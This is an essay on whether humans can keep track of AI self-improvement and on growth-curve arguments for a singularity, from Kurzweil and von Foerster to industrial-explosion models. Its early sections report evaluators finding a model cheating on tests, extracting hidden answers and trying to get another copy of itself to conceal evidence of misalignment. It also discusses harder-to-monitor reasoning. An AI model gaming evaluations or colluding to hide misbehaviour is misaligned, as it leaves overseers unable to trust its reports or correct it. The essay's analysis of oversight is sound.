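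In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats the cheating attempts.

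| Treatment of the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

METR regards none of these figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable judgement, but an intelligence explosion would break the trend, so people who use the trend in place of a missing measurement are partly assuming that no explosion has begun.

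Scores on hard tests in other fields rose just as quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI. QbitAI, a technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that the best score was about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and that OpenAI's newest flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had since scored 97.6% on a corrected version. Epoch declared the tier saturated. ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, recorded a best score of about 0.5% in March 2026 and 62.7% for Astra on its standard setup six months later.

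A score near 100% can show that a model is at least as good as the test requires, but not how much better it is. If one successor to Astra were slightly stronger and another a hundred times stronger, both would get almost full marks on FrontierMath Tier 4.

### Understanding how it works

If people lost the ability to understand AI systems, nobody could explain why a system had acted as it did, even after a long investigation. Researchers have never understood the inside of a large AI model the way engineers understand a bridge. Instead, they rely heavily on the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem.

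METR had access to Sol's raw chain of thought and approved of OpenAI's policy of not training against it. Penalising a model for writing down bad intentions may only teach it to stop writing them down. METR found it reassuring that Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. But OpenAI disclosed incidents to METR in which Sol tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with those its developers intended.

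This makes good behaviour hard to interpret. METR says it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because the model could have learned to evade detection. An ordinary test before release can't settle whether it has, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI has since reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour, since the people checking are less likely to notice a problem, though the report doesn't mean that Astra is hiding anything.

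### Checking the output

Someone who can't follow how an AI reached an answer may still be able to check it. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical claim open for decades. Mathematicians can test a counterexample by calculation, no matter how it was found. People would lose track of AI's work if they had to accept it without being able to tell good results from bad ones.

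Code takes more effort to check. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers use AI to write more than 80% of their code but have to check it line by line, because too often the AI invents something that doesn't work. They now merge eight times as much code each day as they did a few years ago, so unless they have found another way to check it, they must read eight times as much or read less carefully.

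Research can be harder still, because someone first has to decide what counts as a good result. Shivam describes an AI safety problem on which Claude agents closed 97% of the available gap in performance, after two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. They could check the agents' work by reading the score, as long as it measured what they wanted and the agents hadn't tampered with it. Sol's cheating shows that agents can tamper with a score, and as AI takes on vaguer problems, it also becomes harder to write a score that measures what people want.

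### Deciding in time

If people kept the other four abilities but lost the ability to decide in time, they would get their evidence only after the system they might have stopped had helped build its successors.

On 5 November, METR reported that Anthropic's models of 15 July, 113 days earlier, had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. According to Forbes data cited by Shivam, the gaps between Anthropic's leading models shrank from 444 days to 186, then 73, and averaged about 60 in 2026. At the 2026 average, Anthropic would have released nearly two more models before outsiders learned that the warning might already apply. METR judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, so the delay did no known harm. Release dates are a rough guide, since companies decide what to call a new model partly for marketing reasons.

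In July, more than 1,100 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked governments to prepare ways to slow the most advanced AI development, in case automated research began to compound faster than institutions could track it. They did not ask governments to slow development yet. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, described the problem as a failure of coordination, in which "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" even if the laboratories agree that someone should.

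Vinge was more pessimistic. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures that someone else gets it first. If he was right, people might see what was happening and still not stop it. Marcus is right that people are still able to switch AI off, but Vinge and Gao doubt that anyone would choose to do so unless others did too.

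### What different observers would notice

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) asks whether anyone would perceive an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of software minds, which he calls insiders, living in a simulated world while ordinary humans watch from outside.

If the computers running the simulation get faster, the insiders' thoughts and surroundings speed up equally, so they notice no change except that the outside world appears to slow down. The outsiders can record events and replay them in slow motion for a while, but they fall further behind and eventually can monitor only crude statistics. Hutter adds that perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise, so a highly efficient simulated society might look like noise to outsiders too, in which case neither group would see intelligence explode.

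AI research in 2026 lacks the uniform speed-up that this argument needs. An AI system that designs an experiment in a minute and waits a month for the result can measure its own speed against the experiment. Outsiders can watch from a safe distance only if the explosion is directed inwards, with a fixed amount of matter turning into ever more efficient computers. Hutter also describes an outward explosion, in which more and more matter becomes computers and humans soon compete with the machines for resources. He thinks outsiders wouldn't witness a true intelligence singularity in either case, but in an outward explosion they would at least notice the competition.

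Bostrom's comparison with a fall into a black hole, reported by The Week, concerns a different kind of ignorance. The traveller crosses the event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing can return, without noticing. Hutter also uses a black hole, but to illustrate how clocks can disagree. To distant observers, a falling astronaut takes forever to reach the horizon, although the fall is short by the astronaut's own watch. With accelerating minds the effect is reversed, since they could experience an endless future in a time that outsiders measure as finite.

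Bostrom's version defines the singularity by what people can still undo, which comes closest to the ability to decide in time. A traveller can't feel an event horizon, but a physicist who knows the mass of a simple black hole can calculate where its horizon lies. Nobody yet knows what quantity would allow a similar calculation for AI. Hutter adds that a spaceship still outside the horizon may be doomed because its engines are too weak. In 2012 he thought a singularity might already be unavoidable for a similar reason, because societies find it so hard to resist market forces.

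### Has this already happened?

Nobody follows the whole world economy or has read every line of a large computer program. If that counts as losing track, people lost track long before AI could do research. Vinge thought the computer systems of 1993 would already have collapsed under their own complexity without Usenet, an early network of discussion groups where administrators helped one another.

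In his example, no single administrator understood the systems, but when something broke, someone could usually find a person who understood the part that had failed. This suggests that "humans" in the definition should mean people working together, each following part of what is happening. They would lose track when important questions arose that no group of them could answer in time. This test works well for software but less well for the economy, where experts still argue about the causes of crises that ended decades ago. Human knowledge of complicated things was never complete, so the definition has to require a new loss of understanding caused by AI's work on AI.

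Whether humans have lost track also depends on which humans are meant. Companies have unreleased models that are stronger than the public ones, so someone who sees only public releases is always behind. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said, in the statement carried by ETV Bharat, that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the laboratories. Access helps, but METR and Anthropic's own researchers had it and were still unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. A fair test would be whether the people with the best access can keep track. But if those people all worked for the company doing the research, governments would have lost the ability to decide even though somebody was still keeping track.

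Whether humans lose track also depends on their tools. An astronomer with a telescope follows the stars better than one without, and an engineer can use AI to find errors in AI-written code. Vinge expected a lot from such partnerships. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good computer could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. But tools are less helpful when people have to rely on them to check the tools themselves. A second copy of Sol would be a poor inspector of the first, since Sol tried to recruit another copy to hide evidence. Hutter raises the same worry about people who enhance their brains with computers, because the artificial part would do more and more of the thinking until the biological part hardly mattered.

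AI assistance should therefore count only as far as people can test the assistant by other means. They could plant known errors to see whether it finds them, compare models from rival companies, or ask for proofs that a simple program can verify. They need good evidence about the assistant's design, but they don't need to predict everything it will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI theory, points out that whoever approves the design of a smarter successor has to do so without knowing exactly what it will observe, think or do.

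### Bad instruments and slow mysteries

Steady improvement would eventually have exhausted METR's tests even without a runaway process. The measurements also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a new task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although the models were the same. The estimated time horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4.

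With a doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grow about sevenfold in a year. To measure models a year after they reach 16 hours, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person around 110 hours, or almost three working weeks. It would also need enough of these tasks for a reliable average, and a way to establish how long people take to do them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the organization may publish measurements late or skip a model because of limited staff capacity. Ordinary exponential growth and a small budget could explain all this. A test's failure is evidence that people are losing track only if they try hard to replace it, with enough money and access, and still can't keep up.

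People could also lose track of slow progress. Suppose AI systems improved themselves a little each year for a century, and nobody understood how the improvements worked. People would have lost track, but no one would call it a runaway. An AI system needn't be more intelligent than people for them to lose track of what it does. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes an AI that is less competent than a human overall but searches for solutions in places where humans search badly, so its strategies still surprise them.

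Humans could lose track of AI because it is too fast or because it is too hard to understand, and Vinge's two kinds of superhuman mind help to separate these cases. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours running much faster. People could eventually catch up with its work by replaying it slowly, as Hutter's outsiders do at first. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind of a different order, which people might never understand even with more time. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would produce any human insight. If people would catch up during a pause in AI development, then speed was the reason they had lost track.

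### A definition that survives the objections

A better definition of the singularity in the self-improvement sense would be the point after which AI's work on AI produces new systems so fast that people fall further behind with every generation in learning enough to decide whether the next one should go ahead. This would be true even of the best-placed people, using tools they can test independently, although a pause would let them catch up.

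The delay has to be counted in generations of AI, because the importance of a delay of several months depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose a proper review takes six months. If a new model arrives every two months, three teams working in parallel can review them all, and each verdict comes three models late. If a new model arrives every two weeks, each verdict comes thirteen models late, even if the reviewers are just as good. Counting generations also avoids the need to choose a scale for intelligence.

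The new definition can exclude a case that Vinge cared about, in which a strongly superhuman mind appears, stops improving and remains incomprehensible forever because a pause doesn't help anyone understand it. What counts as "enough" is also still a matter of judgement, since people should demand more evidence before approving a system that could do more damage. But the definition no longer requires anyone to foresee every move, and an outside body could use it to record when humans lose track.

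We can work out this kind of delay from METR's reviews only for Anthropic's July models, where the verdict came almost two releases late. One case can't show that the delay is growing. If later reviews of the same quality came four releases late and then eight, even though the reviewers were fully staffed and had all the access they asked for, people would be losing track in the sense that matters here.

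## Accelerating discovery and economic growth

The case for a singularity in the sense of accelerating growth rests mostly on history. Its proponents noticed that growth had sped up over thousands of years, looked for a mechanism that would keep it speeding up, and projected the trend forward. This kind of singularity doesn't depend on whether people can understand the machines.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

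Kurzweil developed the best-known version of the argument. Under his law, each stage of technology supplies the tools for the next, and in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he extends this pattern back to the origin of life. The first steps of life took billions of years, the main body plans of animals took tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands. He treats technology as a continuation of the same series.

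Any single technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as engineers exhaust the method. Kurzweil argues that progress continues because a new method takes over each time. By his count, the integrated circuits of Moore's law were the fifth kind of computing hardware, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. The computing power that $1,000 could buy kept rising through every change.

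He estimated that the rate of technical progress was doubling every ten years and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. A steady doubling every ten years would give only about 15,000, and the first hundred years of progress would take 30 years rather than the 25 he states. His figures require the doubling time to shrink, as he thinks it does.

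His model of computing explains why. He assumes that the power of a computer at a given price is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that W grows in proportion to all the computing power in use. With a fixed budget for computers, W grows exponentially. But people spend more on computers as they improve, and Kurzweil lets that budget grow exponentially too:

rate of change of W = c × e^(gt) × W

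Here t is time, g is the growth rate of the budget and c is a constant. The percentage growth rate of knowledge, c × e^(gt), itself grows exponentially, so W is doubly exponential. Kurzweil solved the equation incorrectly and got t² in the exponent, which gives much slower growth. But the curve he fitted to twentieth-century machines is a true double exponential. On that curve, the doubling time for the calculations per second that $1,000 buys falls from four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and eight months in 2045.

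The curve never reaches infinity, although Kurzweil says that growth will look infinite to people with today's brains. According to *singularity as phase transition* (2011), Kurzweil derives formulas that do reach infinity in the appendix to his 2005 book, then dismisses them because the world is finite, as he does in his network example. Sandberg finds the model's lack of a singularity arbitrary. It results from assuming that the computing budget grows at a fixed rate, regardless of knowledge. If more knowledge made the world richer and led it to spend more on computers, the same equations would have a finite-time singularity. A finite universe is a good reason to expect growth to stop, but it doesn't explain why growth should be doubly exponential until then.

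Kevin Kelly objected in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium) that a singularity of this kind always seems about to happen, and called it an ongoing illusion. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, replied that he had in mind the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but large enough to make it hard to see past. This answers the complaint about infinity but not Kelly's objection, because how far ahead people can see is a matter of judgement, and nothing on the curve distinguishes 2045 from 2035.

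The part of Kurzweil's forecast that can be checked has proved too optimistic. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a critical essay, uses his own later data to put the actual figure at about 10¹⁴, a hundredth of that. If his curve was right about 2000, growth at that year's rate would have given about 10¹⁵ by 2023. By this measure, progress slowed down, when under his law it should have sped up.

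### Who picks the milestones

Kurzweil also collected lists of turning points in the history of life and technology from fifteen sources and plotted them on one chart. The gaps between turning points shrink steadily towards the present, from billions of years to decades. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter in a book critical of such forecasts, objects that the chart shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale rather than an exponential trend.

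People remember recent events in more detail. Anyone who lists the moon landing and the internet separately but treats the whole Stone Age as two or three events will find shrinking gaps between events, whether or not change has sped up. A scholar with the same habit in 1500 would have found the gaps shrinking as they approached 1500. Using fifteen sources doesn't help much if their authors share this habit.

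Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, accepted the milestones but disagreed with Kurzweil. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he took thirteen lists of milestones and measured each milestone's importance by the time until the next one. An exponential and an S-curve both fitted the data, but he preferred the S-curve, which put the fastest change of all time at about the present. Kurzweil replotted the same data and found acceleration.

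Twenty years later, Modis (2022) checked the predictions of the two curves. The exponential predicted milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and Modis found none. The S-curve predicts the next ones for about 2033 and 2078. The test is fair in principle, but its result depends on what Modis counts as a milestone. Someone who counted smartphones or deep learning could conclude that the exponential was on schedule. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* finds that a third curve, a hyperbola with a singularity around 2029, fits Kurzweil's series almost perfectly. It interprets that date as the point after which change will slow down.

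Modis's more general argument for S-curves is that nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculates that an S-curve is visibly different from an exponential once it reaches about 13% of its ceiling. By then only a sevenfold increase remains, too little to be alarming. But nobody knows the ceiling in advance. Modis expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold after 2012. Nvidia's largest processor had about 7 billion transistors that year, and each half of its 2024 Blackwell chip has 104 billion, almost fifteen times as many. Growth will level off eventually, but Modis's method put the limit too low even with excellent data.

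### The population formula that ended in 2026

World population gives a firmer basis than milestones, because a head is a natural unit. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published an article in *Science* with the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve:

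N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the population and t is the date in years. As t approaches 2026.87, the divisor approaches zero and the population goes to infinity. That date is 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The curve typically missed the population estimates by about 7%.

They tried this shape because people can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger population might get better at overcoming nature. Animals compete for food and space, so crowding slows their growth. The article's equation therefore has the growth rate rise with the number of people, and fitting it to the data gave an exponent p of almost exactly 2. A population on such a curve doubles in half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. In 1960, 67 years remained, so the next doubling was due in about 34.

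| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual, from United Nations estimates (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

For decades the sceptics seemed to be wrong. Umpleby published an article in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway between the forecast and the date it predicted. Yet Sandberg says that the curve stopped fitting in 1970, and *End of the world in 2026?* says around 2000.

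Population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year in the late 1960s, when the formula implied only 1.7%, so the actual population moved ahead of the formula's figure. After about 1975, the actual growth rate was below the formula's. By 1994 the formula implied 3% a year and the actual rate was half that, but the total had only just fallen back to the formula's figure. The break therefore appeared in the total some twenty years later than in the growth rate, which is a good reason to track rates in any forecast of this kind.

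*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the formula's failure to its omission of finite resources. Resources are finite, but population growth slowed because women had fewer children, not because of scarcity. Food per person rose as population growth fell. The average number of children per woman dropped from about five in the 1960s to a little over two today, and birth rates usually fell as countries grew richer. Von Foerster and his colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat" to hold families to just above two children, possibly through heavy taxes and legislation, but most countries reached that level without either.

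### More people, more ideas, more people

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed a loop with two links to explain why population might have followed such a curve.

1. More people have more ideas. Each person has some small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast, in percentage terms.
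2. Better technology feeds more people. For most of history, whenever a harvest improved, more children survived until income per person was back at subsistence level.

The second link ties population to technology, so the growth rate of population is also proportional to its size. Doubling the population then quadruples the number of people added each year, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. Von Foerster's team had found the same value without using any economics.

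Kremer tested the model by comparing population growth with population size over the last million years, and found them roughly proportional until recent times. He also used a natural experiment that began at the end of the last ice age, when melting ice sheets raised the seas and cut human populations off from one another for about ten thousand years. The model predicts that the regions with the most people at the start would advance the most. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas had 0.4 and Australia 0.03. On Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania, the population had died out.

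The second test is better because it doesn't depend on ancient growth rates. But it covers only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia also had most of the large animals that people could tame, which might explain its lead even if the number of inventors made no difference.

### Jumps or a smooth curve

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, studied estimates of world output over two million years. Sandberg reports that three exponential growth modes described the series well, and better than a hyperbola did. The modes seem to correspond to hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years respectively. The growth rate hardly changed within each era. Each transition to the next mode, which was about two orders of magnitude faster, took less time than one doubling of the old mode.

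If a fourth mode arrived and the speed-up was similar to the previous two, the world economy would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson suggested that this might happen in the twenty-first century if each mode lasts for roughly the same number of doublings. Such an economy would easily meet the growth definition of a singularity, even though its output would never become infinite. The forecast depends on two past transitions, which are too few for any statistical method to support a strong conclusion. It also leaves the cause of the next transition unexplained.

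In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a smooth curve to world output since 10,000 BC. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* he added random shocks to the growth equation, so that wars, plagues and lucky inventions could push output off the curve. This let him calculate how surprising each data point was given the earlier ones. In the best fit, the equation's exponent was above 1 and output reached infinity in 2047.

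Roodman took the prediction of infinite output as evidence that the world economy is less stable over the long run than ordinary growth models assume, not as a literal forecast. He also showed that an explosion can turn into a collapse when the model includes natural resources that growth uses up. His curve fits two periods poorly. Output rose faster in the Industrial Revolution than the earlier data implied, which looks more like one of Hanson's jumps, and in recent decades it has risen more slowly than the curve. World output grew by almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973 and has since grown by about 3%.

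Other extrapolations give different dates for the singularity. Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, gets about 2040 from a model in which population and technology drive each other. Sandberg lists two more: 2053, from five data points on intellectual revolutions, and about 2080, from a series of economic crises. These dates come from different data and can't all be right, so the fact that they fall in the same century only weakly supports any of them.

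### Guesswork about the distant past

All these curves rely on estimates for times when nobody counted population or output. Researchers have often estimated prehistoric populations by multiplying the area people lived in by an assumed density, and estimates of ancient output usually start from those population figures. In a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel argued that the data before about 1500 are too unreliable to distinguish a steady acceleration from a long flat stretch followed by the Industrial Revolution.

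Population growth has accelerated even if the earliest estimates are badly wrong. If there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 200 million at the time of Christ, population grew by an average of 0.04% a year. If the first figure is ten times too high, the average becomes 0.06%, and if it is ten times too low, the average is under 0.02%. All three rates are tiny compared with the 2.1% of the 1960s. But such errors greatly affect the shape of the growth curve, which determines the predicted date. Garfinkel's doubts therefore remove most of the reason to extend the curve to 2047, even though growth has still sped up over history.

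### The broken link and what might replace it

The fall in birth rates is a more serious objection than poor data because it broke Kremer's feedback loop. More people may still have more ideas, but better technology no longer leads to more people. Modis (2026) finds that the pace of major milestones rose along with the rate of population growth, and he expects both to decline.

A partial answer comes from Heylighen's model, in which, as Sandberg relays it, parents began to have fewer children and invest more in each, so that every child contributes more to technology. Education has worked this way, and the number of researchers has risen much faster than the population. But it can't do so indefinitely, because a country can't have more researchers than people.

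Proponents mainly answer that AI could restore the link. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, makes this case in detail. In Kremer's loop, extra output led to more people, who had more ideas. If AI can do the work of researchers, extra output can provide more computers to run it on. Making a chip takes far less time than the twenty years needed to raise and educate a person, and chip production doesn't fall as people get richer, the way birth rates do. Output, ideas and labour would then all increase one another again, much faster than when growth in labour depended on births.

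This answer is sound as economics, and growth models with machine labour do behave this way. But the historical curve shows only that growth accelerates when output can turn into more inventors. It doesn't show when AI will be able to replace those inventors, so a date such as 2047, which comes from fitting that curve, loses its meaning. The forecast now depends on whether AI can take over nearly all the tasks in research and production.

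### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus asked what an economy would look like as it approached such a singularity. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, published as a working paper in 2015 and in a journal in 2021, he describes two routes and looks for signs of each, mostly in American data.

One way growth could accelerate is if people spend a growing share of their income on computing and everything made with it as these goods get cheaper each year. The fastest-improving part of the economy would then become most of the economy, and overall growth would rise. If that share shrinks instead, sectors that improve slowly, such as haircuts and nursing, will hold growth down.

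The other route is through production. If machines can easily replace workers, companies keep adding machines, a growing share of national income goes to the owners of capital, and economic growth accelerates. Along the way, the capital stock should grow faster than output, information technology should make up a rising share of that capital, and productivity and wage growth should speed up.

Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Spending did not shift towards information goods strongly enough, and productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock did move in the expected direction. But when Nordhaus extrapolated these two trends, the singularity was still roughly a century away, and he concluded that it was not near.

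The data end before today's AI systems existed, so the result can't rule out a change since then. An explosion driven by AI might also begin inside a few companies and appear in national accounts only later. The design of the test is still more useful than its result. Unlike Kurzweil, with his chart of milestones, Nordhaus specified in advance which statistics would have to change in an explosion, and governments publish most of them every year.

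### Ideas are getting harder to find

The growth sense of the singularity requires scientific discovery to accelerate as well as economic output, but the best evidence suggests that discovery is not accelerating. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as the growth rate that research achieves divided by research effort. They measured effort as research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives an effective number of researchers.

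For the United States as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has, if anything, slowed. Research productivity has therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, or roughly 5% a year. At that rate it halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep income per person growing at a constant pace. The paper also found declines in research productivity for chips, crop yields and medicine.

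William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. They estimate that the research effort AI can supply is growing about 25-fold a year, through more computing power and better software, while human research effort is growing about 4% a year. AI's growth has little effect on total research effort while its contribution is small, but once that contribution matches the human one, the total starts to grow at something like AI's rate.

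Bloom's figures allow a rough check. A hundred years of progress at the old pace would halve research productivity almost eight times, making research about 200 times harder. To make that progress in ten years, researchers would also have to advance ten times as fast. Effort would have to jump tenfold at the start and then grow by 70% a year, reaching about 2,000 times its present level by the end. Human researchers could not come close to supplying that much effort, but 70% a year is far slower than 25-fold a year. If AI's effort can stand in for human effort, harder ideas alone wouldn't prevent a century of progress in a decade.

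That condition is doubtful because the researchers in Bloom's study had laboratories, telescopes and patients, and their equipment grew along with their numbers. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, however many AI systems analyse the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments will slow some fields, but they expect better planning and simulation to make up for part of the delay. Their forecast is more believable for fields that need little besides thought than for those where people have to build a particle accelerator or wait for cells to grow.

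### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so it should be among the first sciences to accelerate. In July, an AI model helped find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. In September, OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model, along with the announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

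Two of the results concern famous problems. One enlarges the region in which the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, is known to have no zeros. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would require a far larger region. The other proves the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, for a class of objects called CM abelian varieties. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports that the Hodge proof did not follow the standard procedure.

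Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the claim in the paper, which can be hard when the definitions are complicated. OpenAI says the results without a formal proof could contain errors, so these were unconfirmed claims at the time of release.

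Even for the correct proofs, specialists need time to find out which results are new and which follow easily from known work. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the model, so outsiders can't find out how many problems it failed to solve, or how much people did to choose the problems and select the output. The manuscripts are strong evidence that AI can now produce original mathematics in quantity, but a single release can't establish how fast this ability is growing.

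### Do more results mean more knowledge?

Mathematicians already publish well over 100,000 papers a year, and the 722 new manuscripts equal less than 1% of that. If they matter, it is because of what a few of them prove. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, which holds that the number of first-rate findings in a science grows only with the logarithm of the total investment in it. Each tenfold increase in investment yields about as many first-rate findings as the previous one, and the rest of the output is second-rate. Under this law, two thousand times the effort would produce a great many papers but only a modest number of breakthroughs. The law is a rule of thumb drawn from human science, and AI might do better or worse.

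Someone also has to read and understand the results. If two referees each spent one working week on each of the 722 manuscripts, reviewing them would take about thirty person-years. Formal proofs remove much of the checking, but people still have to work out why a result is true, and they often need that understanding to apply a method elsewhere. Other AI systems could do some of this reading. Under the growth sense of the singularity, a theorem that an AI uses to design a better aircraft wing counts as usable knowledge even if no person ever reads it.

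Bloom and his co-authors avoided the problem of counting papers by measuring what research achieves, such as more transistors on a chip, higher maize yields and the years of life that new treatments save. By their method, research productivity falls tenfold if research effort rises tenfold while all of these keep improving at the same pace.

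## How fast self-reproducing industry could grow

Physical output still depends on people, because nearly every machine needs someone to run it, repair it and build its replacement. If a manufacturer doubles its machinery without hiring anyone, much of the new equipment stands idle. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, gives this as one reason modern economies consume about four-fifths of their output and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Damon Binder trained as a physicist and is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

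If machines did all the physical work, growth would depend on how quickly the whole stock of machines, mines and power plants could build a copy of itself. This wouldn't require any single robot that can copy itself. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* gives the small-scale example of a machine shop, which can make all its own parts given steel, a machinist and enough time. If AI replaces the machinist, and other machines supply the steel and electricity, the shop can double without anyone working in it.

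Suppose a country has equipment worth 100 units. Each year this equipment produces new equipment worth 70% of its own value, and 10% of the existing stock wears out. The stock is 160 units after one year, 256 after two and 410 after three. It doubles about every 1.5 years and grows 110-fold in ten years. This assumes that new equipment starts work at the end of the year. If it started immediately, the stock would grow continuously at a rate of 0.6 a year and double every 1.2 years. The delay between making a machine and using it slows growth, as generation time does in AI research.

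If technology does not change, this growth is exponential, with exponent p = 1. It needs no new ideas, because a second factory can be a copy of the first, so the fall in research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors measured does not slow it. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and William MacAskill discuss why the case for recursive self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software.

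The Industrial Revolution is a partial precedent. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes a study in which population, wages and capital all grew quickly from 1750. Land rents would have soared if the economy had still depended on land as before, but they stayed almost flat, probably because coal and steam had replaced much of what people used to get from fields and forests. Labour then became the main limit on output, and something else could replace labour in that role.

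The current version of the argument comes from Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI. He described the idea of robots doubling their own numbers in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Two later studies develop it in more detail.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the term *industrial explosion* for escalating growth of physical output once machines can build more machines without human labour. Using methods they call rough, they expect this growth to begin after an intelligence explosion and to be slower at first. They divide it into three stages.

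In the first stage, AI directs human workers. They might carry phones or sensors that let an AI watch what they do and advise them in real time, while other AI systems reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that individual workers would become about twice as productive, that better organisation would triple output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs would double it. They round the combined effect to a tenfold increase.

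Binder's figures suggest a much smaller gain. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a four-part series from 2026, he reports that a plant at the 90th percentile of its industry gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than an average plant. He thinks AI could close about a third of the gap between good and bad plants. The two studies may not measure quite the same gap, but tripling output through better organisation looks optimistic.

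In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of the initial doubling time starts from American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with physical capital worth $5.4 trillion (their note gives both figures in billions, evidently by mistake). At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce their own value in new equipment. Paying people and building complex factories would lengthen this, but running day and night under AI management would shorten it, so Davidson and Hadshar settle on a year or less.

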